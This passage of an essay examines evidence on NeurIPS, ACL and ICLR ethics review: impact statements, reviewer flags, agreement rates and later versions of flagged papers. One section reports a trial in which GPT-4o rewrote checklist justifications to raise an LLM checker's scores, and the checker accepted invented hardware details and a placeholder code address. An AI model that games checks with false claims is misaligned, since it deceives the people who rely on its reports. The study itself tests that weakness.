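The word "surveillance" occurs 79 times in the 2020 statements, so at most 79 of the 1,898 papers, about 4%, used it. Some of those authors may have been thinking of surveillance by companies or spouses. Authors who didn't use the word may still have had governments in mind and written about the police or political repression. The count therefore gives only a rough idea of how many authors thought of states.

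A few statements clearly did concern powerful users. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one that lists benefits and then says that any reinforcement learning method, including the authors' own, could serve "military activities". But this is a single sentence at the end of a favourable statement, and it applies to all of reinforcement learning.

Benotti and Blackburn say they did not code misuse separately because what counts as misuse is less clear than what counts as harm to a vulnerable group. Citizens would call censorship misuse, for example, but the ministry censoring them would not.

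Liu and colleagues come closest to the problem when they warn authors that focusing on bad actors can lead them to overlook harms caused by well-intentioned people. They add that the two call for different remedies. Restricting access to code may stop a bad actor, while well-intentioned users may need to understand a model's limitations better. Neither remedy would do much about the ministry, which already has access, understands the chatbot well and intends the result.

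Authors may still have thought about governments, despite the lack of a code. Ashurst and colleagues have published their dataset, so anyone could check by searching the 2020 statements for mentions of censors, police and armies.

### Authors on how they wrote their statements

Even a well-written statement could take only half an hour to write. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 74% of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. A large majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and about 84% had written it without help from anyone but their co-authors.

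When asked about the requirement to write a statement, some authors were openly scornful. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," said one. Another expected statements to become "pro forma" as authors looked to the previous year's papers for inspiration. Others felt unqualified to judge the effects of their work. Some who supported the requirement most valued the thinking it involved, and one said that it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

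Authors had little reason to put much effort into their statements. More than 75% of those who had submitted thought that reviewers ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how they would be assessed. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that NeurIPS told authors in its guidance that it would not reject a paper solely because of the statement, but said in the call for papers that it could reject one on ethical grounds. In the survey, 92% said that seeing examples would have helped.

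Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed fifty volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social media, who are not a representative sample of NeurIPS authors. People with strong feelings for or against the requirement were probably more likely to answer. The survey did not ask about misuse by governments or developers. It shows that some authors were thoughtful and others dismissive, but it can't establish how common each group was.

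Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers with experience at twelve technology companies. At least 16 of the 25 said they began to consider the impact statement only close to the paper deadline. By then it is too late to change the study's design.

All but two interviewees confused preventing harm to society with other concerns, such as protecting study participants or keeping the research honest. One described at length how a team had protected its participants' privacy, then realised after a follow-up question that this had nothing to do with what happens once others use the results. Specialists in responsible AI made the same mistake. If this confusion is common, some authors who tick "yes" to say they discussed societal impact may have discussed something else.

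Academics seem to have similar difficulties. Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed academic computing researchers and found, according to Deng and colleagues, that the researchers often lacked the training and experience to deal with unintended consequences, as well as opportunities to work with experts from other backgrounds. They also had little incentive to think about harm, because doing so could slow publication.

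Deng and colleagues did not count misuse by governments or developers, but several researchers raised concerns about their own employers' conduct. One said it would be unfair to expect researchers to reduce harms "when the product people are the ones who misuse our research". Another recalled that a team had built facial recognition into tools for the company's own workers and disregarded the researchers' guidelines. A third said that once product teams had taken a result, "they can really do whatever". These researchers worried about what their employers might do with legitimate access to their work, yet many thought the product teams should be the ones to assess the risk.

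Some researchers had reasons not to put worries about harm in writing. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software for images had thought about misuse, especially by users under 18, but said nothing because the manager was excited about the project. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made people afraid to raise possible harms with managers. An impact statement carries its authors' names and, in such cases, their employer's, so a nervous employee is unlikely to use it to raise for the first time the concern that the company might abuse the method. About a third of the 2020 papers had authors from both universities and companies, so the problem could extend well beyond industrial laboratories.

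In one interview, a computational biologist said it was unnecessary to worry about bioweapons because they are hard to build and the government would notice anyone trying. This reasoning may or may not be right about bioweapons, but it clearly doesn't work when the government itself is the user.

The same interviews provide the best support for the defence that writing a statement prompts reflection. After talking about their work, participants went through a template of questions about who might use it, whom it might affect and what could go wrong. The computational biologist and a researcher at a financial technology company had at first thought only of deliberate misuse and seen little need for an assessment. During the exercise, both identified ways people might misuse their work by accident and agreed that these were worth writing down. However, they did this in an hour-long session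 with an interviewer, which offers much more help than a blank section at the end of a paper.

Reflecting near the deadline might still influence an author's next project. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested testing this by interviewing authors and by comparing what they discussed in one year with what they worked on in the next, but nobody seems to have done so. We have reasonable evidence that many statements were short and hurried, but only scattered remarks from authors about whether writing them did any good.

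### A trial of automated help with the checklist

Authors at NeurIPS now answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question on the paper checklist and add a short justification. In one example from 2024, an author answered "not applicable" to a question about proofs and explained, "There is no theory in this paper." In another, an author answered a question about crediting other people's work by naming two algorithms and adding, "We have cited them." These examples may not be typical.

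That year NeurIPS offered authors a language model to check their answers before they submitted their papers. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) ran the trial with OpenAI's GPT-4 and describe it in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. For each of the fifteen checklist questions, the model received the paper, the author's answer and the conference's guidelines, and returned comments and a score. Reviewers never saw the results. Authors made 234 submissions to the model, covering 184 different papers.

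Of 63 authors surveyed after using the assistant, about 70% said its advice was useful, and about 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. They had expected more beforehand, however, and most authors who used the assistant did not answer this second survey. The most common complaints were that its comments were inaccurate (20 of 52 authors) and that it was too strict (14). It found room for improvement in at least eight of the fifteen checklist answers in every submission.

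The advice seems to have changed the checklist answers more than the research. Asked about their planned changes, 14 authors said they would write fuller justifications on the checklist, and six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. None of the main changes that Goldberg and colleagues list concerns harm to society. In 40 cases an author submitted the same paper twice, and more than half of the justifications that these authors rewrote at least doubled in length. Three of these authors changed their answer on societal impact from "not applicable" to "yes", which is the only sign in the trial that the assistant may have prompted anyone to reconsider that question. The checklist asks about negative effects and safeguards against misuse, but not about who might do the harm, and Goldberg and colleagues did not check whether the answers mentioned governments or developers.

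The model was particularly unreliable on ethics. Goldberg and colleagues ran it several times on the same papers to see whether its scores were stable. On the question of whether the research follows the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, the scores varied about as much between runs on one paper as between different papers. On the other fourteen questions, they varied less between runs than between papers.

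Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could cheat. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's comments, leaving the papers unchanged. It had three attempts at each answer and kept the version with the highest score. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false, but the assistant still gave full marks to an invented description of the hardware used in an experiment and to a placeholder web address given as the location of the paper's code.

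The assistant was only meant to help authors, who gain nothing by fooling it, but the result would matter if a conference used such a tool to screen papers. A newer model might detect a fake web address, which can be checked. It would have more trouble with a justification in which the three researchers claim to have thought carefully about censorship, because nothing in the paper can confirm or refute that claim. Human reviewers have the same problem, and any author can now ask a chatbot to write such a justification.

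## Which papers reviewers flagged, how far they agreed and what was decided

If authors leave a harm out of their paper, a reviewer has to notice it. Since 2020 conference organisers have published some figures on how often reviewers flagged papers on ethical grounds and what happened next. The figures are spread across blog posts and committee reports, and the organisers did not all count the same things.

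The NeurIPS 2020 figures come from a statement by the program chairs, quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) and *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) were written by people who helped to run those rounds. A shorter post from NeurIPS (2023) covers the 2023 round.

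Language researchers have kept fuller records of what happened to papers after they were flagged. The ethics chairs of NAACL (2021), the conference of ACL's North American chapter, wrote one account. ACL's ethics committees reported to the association in its *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) and *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), and ACL (2021) gives the number of submissions in 2021. Ethics chairs also add numbers to a shared table, ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, which includes EMNLP, another large conference on language processing. For ICLR 2023, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) cites the chairs' count of flagged papers, and Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview* gives the number of submissions.

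### Flags, conditions and rejections

| Reviewing round | Submissions | Flagged papers | Conditional acceptances | Ethics rejections | Source for flags and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to ethics reviewers | 7 | 4 | Computational Complexity |
| EMNLP 2020 | – | 15 | 8 | 6 | ACL |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 | Bengio and colleagues |
| NAACL 2021, all tracks | 1,967 | 156 | 15 recommended | 4 recommended | NAACL |
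| ACL 2021 | 3,350 | 247 | 28 recommended | 0 recommended | ACL |
| NeurIPS 2022, both tracks | 10,858 | 500 or 474 | 4 recommended for this or rejection, datasets track only | The same 4; no figure for the main track | Luccioni and colleagues; NeurIPS |
| ICLR 2023 | 4,955 | 190 | – | – | Nishi and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 | – | – | NeurIPS |
| ACL Rolling Review 2024 | – | 391 | – | 4 recommended | ACL |

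A dash means that the source gives no figure. The NAACL totals and the figure of 500 are sums over tracks.

Reviewers flagged roughly 3% to 5% of submissions at NeurIPS and ICLR, and 7% to 8% at the two language conferences of 2021. Rejections on ethical grounds are far rarer. The NeurIPS chairs reported five among the 18,589 main-track submissions of 2020 and 2021, or about one in 3,700.

The two counts for NeurIPS 2022 come from successive teams of organisers. Luccioni and colleagues report 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the separate track for datasets and benchmarks. A year later, NeurIPS gave 362 and 112 for the same round, without explaining the change. The 2023 organisers were "heartened" that reviewers had flagged fewer dataset papers than the year before, 107 against 112. By the earlier count, the number had risen from 81 to 107. The share of submissions flagged in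 that track fell by either count, because the number of submissions more than doubled.

NeurIPS does not seem to have published flag counts for any year after 2023. Its calls for ethics reviewers in 2024 (NeurIPS, 2024) and 2026 mention past rejections on ethical grounds but not how many there were. In their retrospective on 2025, the program chairs reported 11 cases in which a paper was penalized because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, but they gave no figures on ethics review.

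### The four rejections of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS had an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed only the 13 papers that reviewers had both flagged and rated highly on technical grounds. According to the chairs' statement, the conference rejected four for ethical reasons, after an assessment that involved the technical reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs. It accepted seven on condition that their authors thoroughly revised the broader impact section or made other changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. It presumably accepted the other two without conditions.

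Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS gained the power to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds only in 2021. This contradicts both the chairs' statement and the 2020 call for papers, in which the chairs explicitly reserved that power. Prunkl and colleagues repeat the chairs' figures, and VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections on ethical grounds, but probably neither had independent information. Liu and colleagues may have been thinking of NeurIPS's narrower promise to authors not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, which still allowed rejection for a serious ethical problem.

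Luccioni and colleagues reported that, in 2022, participants were still asking on the reviewing site whether ethical issues alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper.

The chairs did not say what was wrong with the four papers. Computational Complexity comments that there could be legitimate reasons for rejection, such as a breach of professional ethics or results based on biased data, but that there is a "fine line" between rejecting papers for such reasons and rejecting them because one dislikes the outcome or the questions. Without the chairs' reasons, outsiders can't judge which kind of rejection these were, and later reviewers can't use the decisions as precedents.

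### Milder decisions after 2020

In 2021 NeurIPS assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, including those with little chance of acceptance, so that all authors could benefit from the advice. It conditionally accepted eight of the 265 flagged papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2020 ethics reviewers had seen 13 papers, 11 of which were either conditionally accepted or rejected on ethical grounds.

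NeurIPS did become milder, but by less than the raw totals suggest, because the 2020 papers had already passed technical review. Bengio and colleagues report that NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers in 2021, which is about 42. Including the one paper rejected on ethical grounds, about 43 were probably good enough technically, and the conference rejected or imposed conditions on nine of these, about a fifth. Reviewers may also have flagged more minor problems once they had a box to tick.

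The one main-track rejection of 2021 came about because the chairs decided that the authors could not realistically make the required changes before the deadline for the final version. All eight conditionally accepted papers were eventually accepted. Liu and colleagues note that these were the only papers for which NeurIPS checked compliance with the ethics reviewers' recommendations before acceptance. For the other 34 or so accepted papers, NeurIPS relied on the authors to make any changes they had promised.

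EMNLP appointed its ethics chairs in 2020 only after technical review had ended. Of the 15 papers the chairs looked at, 14 were either accepted conditionally or rejected, similar to the outcome at NeurIPS that year. These figures may be recommendations rather than final decisions, because the table they come from lists NAACL's recommendations under the same headings.

At NAACL, the ethics chairs' recommendations differed considerably from the final decisions. The ethics chairs first removed spurious flags, which left 113 of 156 papers for full ethics review. They made recommendations only on the 30 papers that track chairs had not already marked for likely rejection. They recommended accepting 11, accepting 15 with conditions and rejecting four. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), the program chairs say they accepted seven papers conditionally, six of which were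 eventually accepted. The ethics chairs point out that some of the papers they recommended accepting may have been rejected for unrelated reasons. These records therefore do not show how often program chairs overruled the ethics committee.

Most of NAACL's conditions concerned approval of studies on human subjects and compliance with websites' terms of service. The program chairs concluded that a conference committee was not the best group to enforce such standards. A committee sees a study only after it is finished, and it lacks a lawyer's knowledge of data rights and the months that an institutional review board may take to settle a protocol. The chairs wanted universities' review boards and legal departments to do most of this work before submission, and suggested that ACL might set up a standing board for authors without access to either.

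This is good advice for problems of consent and copyright, but it would do less for the three researchers with the cheaper way to train a chatbot to refuse requests. A review board would ask whether they had treated their raters properly, and would probably approve the study without asking who else could use the method. The program chairs did add that somebody would have to educate the boards about AI's implications for society.

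The NAACL (2021) slides on the process include a sample condition that covers later use. It required an unnamed paper to discuss what deploying the technology would mean, who might suffer if it failed and which malicious uses "regulators" should be aware of. This implies that a government would protect people from misuse, but the three researchers are concerned with misuse by a government.

NAACL's ethics chairs recruited 38 reviewers from 22 countries and did not let anyone review a paper from the country where they worked, to reduce the risk of repercussions for committee members. This sensibly protects reviewers who have to criticise work that their own government might like, but it also means that the reviewers who know a country's institutions best do not review the papers written there.

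ACL Rolling Review sent 75 of its 391 flagged papers to full ethics review in 2024. The chairs give outcomes for 56 of them: one had no ethical issue, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major issues, and four deserved rejection. Authors receive their reviews before deciding whether to submit a paper to a particular conference. They submitted 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues to ACL's 2024 conference, which accepted 12, including five in a secondary publication called Findings. When the chairs report what happened to the papers with major issues, they count 26 rather than 27. Authors submitted seven of these, and the conference accepted three after considering the authors' replies and the senior area chairs' recommendations.

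Of the four papers recommended for rejection, only one was then submitted to ACL, which rejected it. A severe ethics review may have deterred some authors from submitting. But papers with major ethical problems may also have had worse technical reviews, and authors could have chosen another venue.

### Subjects of the flags

NeurIPS reviewers could mark one or more areas of concern on the form. The counts below cover the main track. The 2021 counts come from Bengio and colleagues, and those for the two later years come from the 2023 NeurIPS post.

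| Area of concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate applications and impact, including human rights | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Research integrity, including plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
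| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 |
| All flagged papers | 265 | 362 | 395 |

Harmful applications accounted for about 20% of flagged papers in 2021, 13% in 2022 and 19% in 2023. The published percentages for 2023 are slightly higher than these, apparently because the organisers divided by the previous year's total. Most other flags concerned data, privacy, bias or the conduct of the research. Flags for discrimination jumped in 2023, partly because a new form required reviewers to name at least one area. In 2022, reviewers named no area for 80 papers and ticked "I don't know" for another 38.

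A flag for harmful applications could cover many concerns. Bengio and colleagues mention text and image generators that could produce misinformation, face and voice recognition that criminal justice agencies might use, and papers that uncritically promoted police profiling. So reviewers sometimes objected to uses by the state, but in these examples the application is apparent from the paper or its subject. A reviewer will readily connect face recognition with the police, but has to imagine how a government ministry might use a method that halves the number of comparisons needed to train a chatbot.

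The papers that ACL Rolling Review's ethics committee saw in 2024 were closer to alignment research. Attacks on language models were one of three prominent themes, along with building text collections and the suitability of language models for particular uses. The committee advised researchers who find a vulnerability to tell the company before publishing and give it a chance to fix the problem. They could then publish even if the company had done nothing. This advice comes from computer security and assumes that a company wants to stop outsiders from attacking its model. If citizens find a way around a chatbot's censorship, telling its developer first would help the censor.

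### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. The analysis omits another 215 papers with ethics reviews because NeurIPS rejected them and their authors did not agree to publication. The sample therefore includes every accepted paper with an ethics review but few of the rejected ones, where one would expect the worst problems.

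About 70% of the reviews raised issues that needed ethical judgement, such as racial bias, dubious datasets or surveillance. About 22% raised policy issues, such as missing information about review board approval. Some reviewers thought about powerful users. One wrote that a method for identifying people from a few of their decisions would probably interest marketers and law enforcement, and warned of abuse. Liu and colleagues did not count such remarks.

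Reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the 96 reviews (67%) and removing some in six (6%). In 49 reviews they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, but in only 26 did they ask them to take steps to reduce the harm, and a fuller discussion of possible protections was sometimes enough. The material they wanted removed included an example of an attack, a discredited set of images and some experiments that predicted whether people were attractive.

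In 14 reviews, ethics reviewers attributed a problem to a whole subfield or to machine learning in general, and several used this to argue against rejection. One reviewer of a paper on conditional generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images to order, accepted that people could misuse the technique. The reviewer thought this problem was not unique to it, however, and that the concern "does not preclude acceptance". Another thought that an image-generation paper shared the ethical issues of its subfield because it advanced that subfield, although its algorithm raised none of its own.

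These are the closest we have to precedents for the three researchers' paper. They suggest that an ethics reviewer who noticed its value to censors would ask for a paragraph about censorship and let the paper through. That would be fair to one team, but the same reasoning would excuse the next team, as it does when authors blame their subfield, so review would never restrict the technique.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews. When they replied to a reviewer who had suggested changes, they were open to making at least some of them. Bengio and colleagues counted replies to only 31% of all 452 ethics reviews of 2021, which included reviews of rejected papers. Authors also defended their work, pointing to its benefits in 15 replies and limiting the situations in which it should apply in 12. One team hoped that researchers would use its model but did not want anyone to use it in production,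 a wish it cannot enforce once the model is public.

### The same papers before two committees

All these counts depend on a technical reviewer or area chair raising a flag. The best evidence on how reliably they did so comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which Beygelzimer and colleagues had two committees review each of 882 papers. They randomly split the assigned reviewers and area chairs between the two copies and made sure no senior area chair handled both. Because neither committee knew about the other, a reviewer had no reason to expect someone else to catch a problem.

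One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were in both groups.

If the two sets of committees had picked their papers at random, they would have had about 0.6 papers in common on average (23 × 22 / 882). They actually had three in common, five times as many. Random picking would produce an overlap of three or more only about 2% of the time, so the flags reflected something real about the papers.

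A flag from one committee was a poor guide to whether another would flag the same paper. The second committee flagged 13% of the papers that the first flagged (3 of 23) and about 2% of those it did not (19 of 859). If the three researchers' paper had been in the experiment and one committee had flagged it, the other probably would not have.

Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance in one number. For two committees it can be written as

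κ = 1 − (observed disagreements / disagreements expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. The committees disagreed on whether to flag 39 papers. Random flagging at the same rates would have produced about 43.9 disagreements, so kappa is 1 − 39/43.9, or about 0.11. The same formula gives about 0.35 for decisions to accept or reject, which Beygelzimer and colleagues already considered noisy.

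The overlap percentages come from the published counts, and the chance calculations and kappas were calculated from those counts. All of these figures rest on very few papers. One fewer shared paper would have lowered the kappa for flags to about 0.07, and one more would have raised it to 0.16. The 95% interval for the 13% repeat rate runs from about 3% to 34%. Even at the top of this range, a second committee would have missed about two-thirds of the papers the first one flagged.

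A likely reason is that a flag usually depends on one person. Across the whole conference, 97% of flagged papers were flagged by a single reviewer, and only eight were flagged by more than one. Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 25 review histories from ICLR. In most of them, one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern and the others discussed technical matters. Adding reviewers would catch more papers but also produce more false flags. The two sets of committees in the NeurIPS experiment together flagged 42 papers, nearly twice as many as either flagged alone.

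NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers in 2021, against 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29%, against 20% overall. A flag may have hurt a paper's chances or discouraged its authors, but reviewers may equally have flagged papers that were already weak. In the duplication experiment, 39 papers had a flag on only one of their two copies. Comparing the scores and decisions for those copies would come closer to isolating the flag's effect, though a reviewer who flags a paper may also be stricter in general.

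### Disagreement among ethics reviewers

Ethics reviewers agreed more often than this, at least about papers that somebody had already flagged. In 2021, two ethics reviewers assessed each of 202 papers. Bengio and colleagues report that at least one reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61% of these papers, and that in 42% of those cases the other reviewer did see one. Both reviewers therefore saw an issue in about 80 papers, neither did in about 70, and they disagreed on about 50.

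The ethics reviewers disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. If neither reviewer was systematically stricter, kappa is about 0.49, well above the figures for flags and for acceptance. The comparison is rough because technical reviewers had already selected the papers, and because ethics reviewers discussed each paper, so some may have read a colleague's opinion before settling on their own. Still, the figures suggest that noticing a problem was harder than judging one that somebody had pointed out.

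Ethics reviewers agreed less about whether the authors had dealt with the issue. On about 35% of the papers, one reviewer thought the authors had failed to acknowledge it and the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately. This is awkward because the usual remedy is a better discussion of the issue, and one reviewer could accept a discussion that another would send back.

Bengio and colleagues did not expect perfect agreement, but thought better guidance might help. Guidance could settle whether a paper needs to report approval from a review board, but it is less clear that it could settle how much a censor gains from a new training method. Two well-informed people could read the same instructions and still give different estimates.

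### False flags and missed papers

Many flags were mistakes. For roughly 35% of the papers with two ethics reviews in 2021, both reviewers found no ethical issue. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for example because the results were poorly presented. Others had reported plagiarism, which was outside the scope of ethics review, though the organisers blamed themselves for listing it on the form.

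In 2022 reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without naming any area of concern. The organisers checked them all by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. In the datasets track they confirmed a problem in 31 of the 81 flagged papers. They rated two problems minor, 25 serious and four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

Luccioni and colleagues relayed a suggestion that NeurIPS require reviewers to explain each flag in a text box. Alikhani and Prabhakaran explain that ACL Rolling Review already requires reviewers to justify each flag. Requiring an explanation makes careless flags easier to discard, but it doesn't help when a reviewer misses a concern.

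Papers that reviewers should have flagged but did not are harder to count. Late in the 2021 review, the NeurIPS program chairs searched submissions for the names of datasets, such as Tiny Images, whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons, and for work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Both searches turned up papers that reviewers had missed. The 2022 organisers searched again, using terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition". Neither team published the number of papers it found this way.

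Bengio and colleagues recommended systematic searches early in future rounds. These would work well for withdrawn datasets, because authors who use one must name it, and tolerably for surveillance. They would not work for the three researchers' paper, because searching for its relevant words, "preference", "reward" and "refusal", would return a large share of current research on chatbots, including work on preventing them from helping to build weapons. A newer language model could read each paper and suggest possible users, but somebody would still have to decide which suggestions deserved a flag.

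### Review as education

The organisers would not regard the small number of rejections as a failure. Bengio and colleagues describe ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" and say they wanted to prompt reflection rather than police submissions. Luccioni and colleagues preferred to guide researchers on harms and dual uses rather than penalise them, partly because laws and ethical standards differ between countries. NAACL's ethics chairs thought that a punitive process would be counterproductive and that it made little sense to call papers wholly ethical or unethical.

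The educational benefit to authors is a strong argument against judging ethics review by how many papers it stops. It also explains why NeurIPS had ethics reviewers assess papers that had little chance of acceptance. There is some evidence for this benefit. Some authors told the organisers that they had gained from the reviews. Bengio and colleagues say that these authors significantly improved their papers, but do not say how many did so.

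The defence depends on review remaining educational. Low agreement does limited damage when a flag leads to advice, since it only means that one author gets useful comments on censorship and another with a similar paper doesn't. If a flag could block publication, one team would lose its paper while another published the same kind of method, largely because different people had read them. A conference that wanted to hold papers back would need much more reliable flags than NeurIPS had in 2021, or a different way of selecting papers for scrutiny.

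Education could also have effects that the conference records do not capture. A researcher who reads the ethics guidelines, thinks about who might use a planned method and drops the project never submits a paper. A researcher who expects NeurIPS to object and sends the work to a less demanding venue doesn't appear in the records either, so they can't be used to distinguish cases where ethics review worked from cases where it was avoided. Technical reviewers can also mark a paper down for an ethical problem without flagging it, and if the paper is rejected, it counts as an ordinary rejection.

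Unlike NeurIPS and ICML, ICLR publishes the reviews of every submission, including the ethics flags. Outsiders can therefore, in principle, check what became of a flagged paper by comparing it with any later version its authors make public.

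## What happened to flagged papers after rejection

In September 2026, Nishi and colleagues published what appears to be the only study to make this comparison. They collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and searched their 185,194 public reviews for ethics flags. The 2021 records had none. From 2022 onwards they found 2,498 flagged papers, and the yearly count rose from 107 to 1,100. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Most of these probably failed on technical grounds, as rejected papers usually do, rather than over ethics.

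### Matching and coding the later versions

A search by title alone would have missed some later versions. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) estimates that 11.4% of computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 appeared in a peer-reviewed venue under a different title. Nishi and colleagues therefore searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, using variants of each title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They narrowed the 6,618 candidates to 601 top matches, read each pair of papers and kept 446 matches, covering 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers.

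For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and chose one of five labels. "Procedures" covered things such as consent, oversight and access to data, while "methods" covered data, models, evaluations and experimental design. They counted a change as mainly rhetorical if the authors had only narrowed a claim or added a discussion of harms.

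| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1.1% |

The authors did not change the research itself in 370 of the 446 papers (83%). In the other 76 (17%), they made changes such as removing identifying details, obtaining consent, adding a safety evaluation or restricting access to data.

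### Concessions made and dropped

Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. In 11 cases the research had apparently changed, in six the authors were already following the practice in question, and in eight there was no apparent change. They chose the papers for variety, so these proportions mean little.

Authors often answered ethical criticism at length during the discussion period and conceded part of it, but some of these concessions are missing from later versions of their papers. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' leverage. Authors benefit from agreeing with reviewers during the discussion, when reviewers can still raise their scores, but reviewers have no further say after a rejection. Independent evidence supports the first half of this explanation. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues,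 2025) compared scores before and after authors' replies at ICLR 2024 and 2025, and found that a thoughtful reply can shift reviewers' views of a borderline paper.

Authors who drop a concession may have been sincere when they made it. Suppose the three researchers with the cheaper training method promise a reviewer a section on censorship, and ICLR then rejects the paper for weak experiments. They will probably spend the next month on experiments, and nobody at the next conference will know about the promise. Nishi and colleagues do not count dropped concessions or quote any interview remarks about them, so the motive remains a guess.

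In other cases the authors never conceded the ethical concern. Several treated it as a dispute about the customs of their discipline. In at least one case, resolving the concern probably would not have saved the paper, because the reviewer who raised it gave the paper a 6, while the other reviewers gave it a 4 or 5.

Three authors agreed to be interviewed. One had mainly added a table and more metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. This author compared peer review to a coin flip. The third had done much more, cutting the aspect that reviewers had fixed on and recruiting 5,000 people for another round of annotation, but still called peer review "really about an editorial process" and thought its power lay in shaping "what stories get seen".

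### Which way the errors run

The largest gap in the study is the 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers for which Nishi and colleagues confirmed no later version. An author who gives up a project because of a flag has responded more strongly than one who adds a consent form, but doesn't appear in the results. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that the study therefore understates the influence of flags. If one in twenty of the missing papers had been dropped over ethics, that would add about 70 cases to the 76 in which the research changed.

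If ethics flags led authors to abandon projects, flagged papers should turn up elsewhere less often than other rejected papers. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, reports that 28.8% of 24,900 papers rejected by ICLR between 2017 and 2025 turned up elsewhere, not far above the 24% for flagged papers. This small gap would suggest that flags rarely end projects, but I would not rely on the comparison, because the 28.8% is hard to reconcile with another of Huang's results. Huang matched so many submissions to Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, that at least two-thirds of the rejected ones must have had a record there.

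Some flags were probably unfounded, and an author who ignores a mistaken flag has done nothing wrong. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers dismissed roughly a third of the flags. If a third of the 446 flags here were mistaken and none of those led to a change, the 76 changes would amount to about a quarter of the justified flags, which is still a small minority but higher than the 17% for all flags.

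The timing of the versions also makes authors look less responsive than they may be. About 44% of the flags date from 2026, which left those authors little time to redo experiments, and the versions that appeared quickly probably changed least. Nishi and colleagues do not explain how they treated preprints first posted before the review ended. If any are among the 446, their authors posted them before there was a flag to respond to.

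Other problems could make the study overstate the effect of flagging. Authors revise papers for many reasons, and some of the 76 might have added a safety evaluation without being flagged. The study has no comparison group of unflagged rejected papers, which would help to separate these cases. It also relies on authors' own reports, so a newly reported safeguard may reflect a change in the text but not in the work itself.

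Four researchers coded the papers and met regularly to calibrate their labels, but they report no measure of agreement. The direction of any resulting error is hard to determine. The doubtful cases are probably changes that could count as either rhetorical or procedural, such as an added sentence about how a dataset will be released. If a tenth of the 370 papers coded as unchanged or rhetorical had in fact made real changes, the share with real changes would rise from 17% to 25%.

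Only three of the 25 invited authors replied. Authors with a grievance against reviewers had more reason to talk than authors embarrassed about a broken promise. The interviews are useful as illustrations, but they don't show what most authors think.

None of these corrections alone would make changed papers the majority, so the finding that most traceable authors did not change their research is fairly solid. The study is much weaker evidence of how flags affect research overall, because it also leaves out the flagged papers that ICLR accepted.

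The results are also hard to apply to dual-use work, because Nishi and colleagues do not break them down by type of concern, and only four of the 25 histories concerned harmful applications. Someone flagged over privacy can delete names from a dataset, but the three researchers can't rule out the censor's use without giving up the method itself, so they can only write about the problem or abandon the paper.

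### What a rejection withholds

ICLR keeps rejected papers public, so anyone can still read them. At NeurIPS and ICML, access to a rejected paper depends largely on whether there is a preprint, unless the authors choose to publish the paper.

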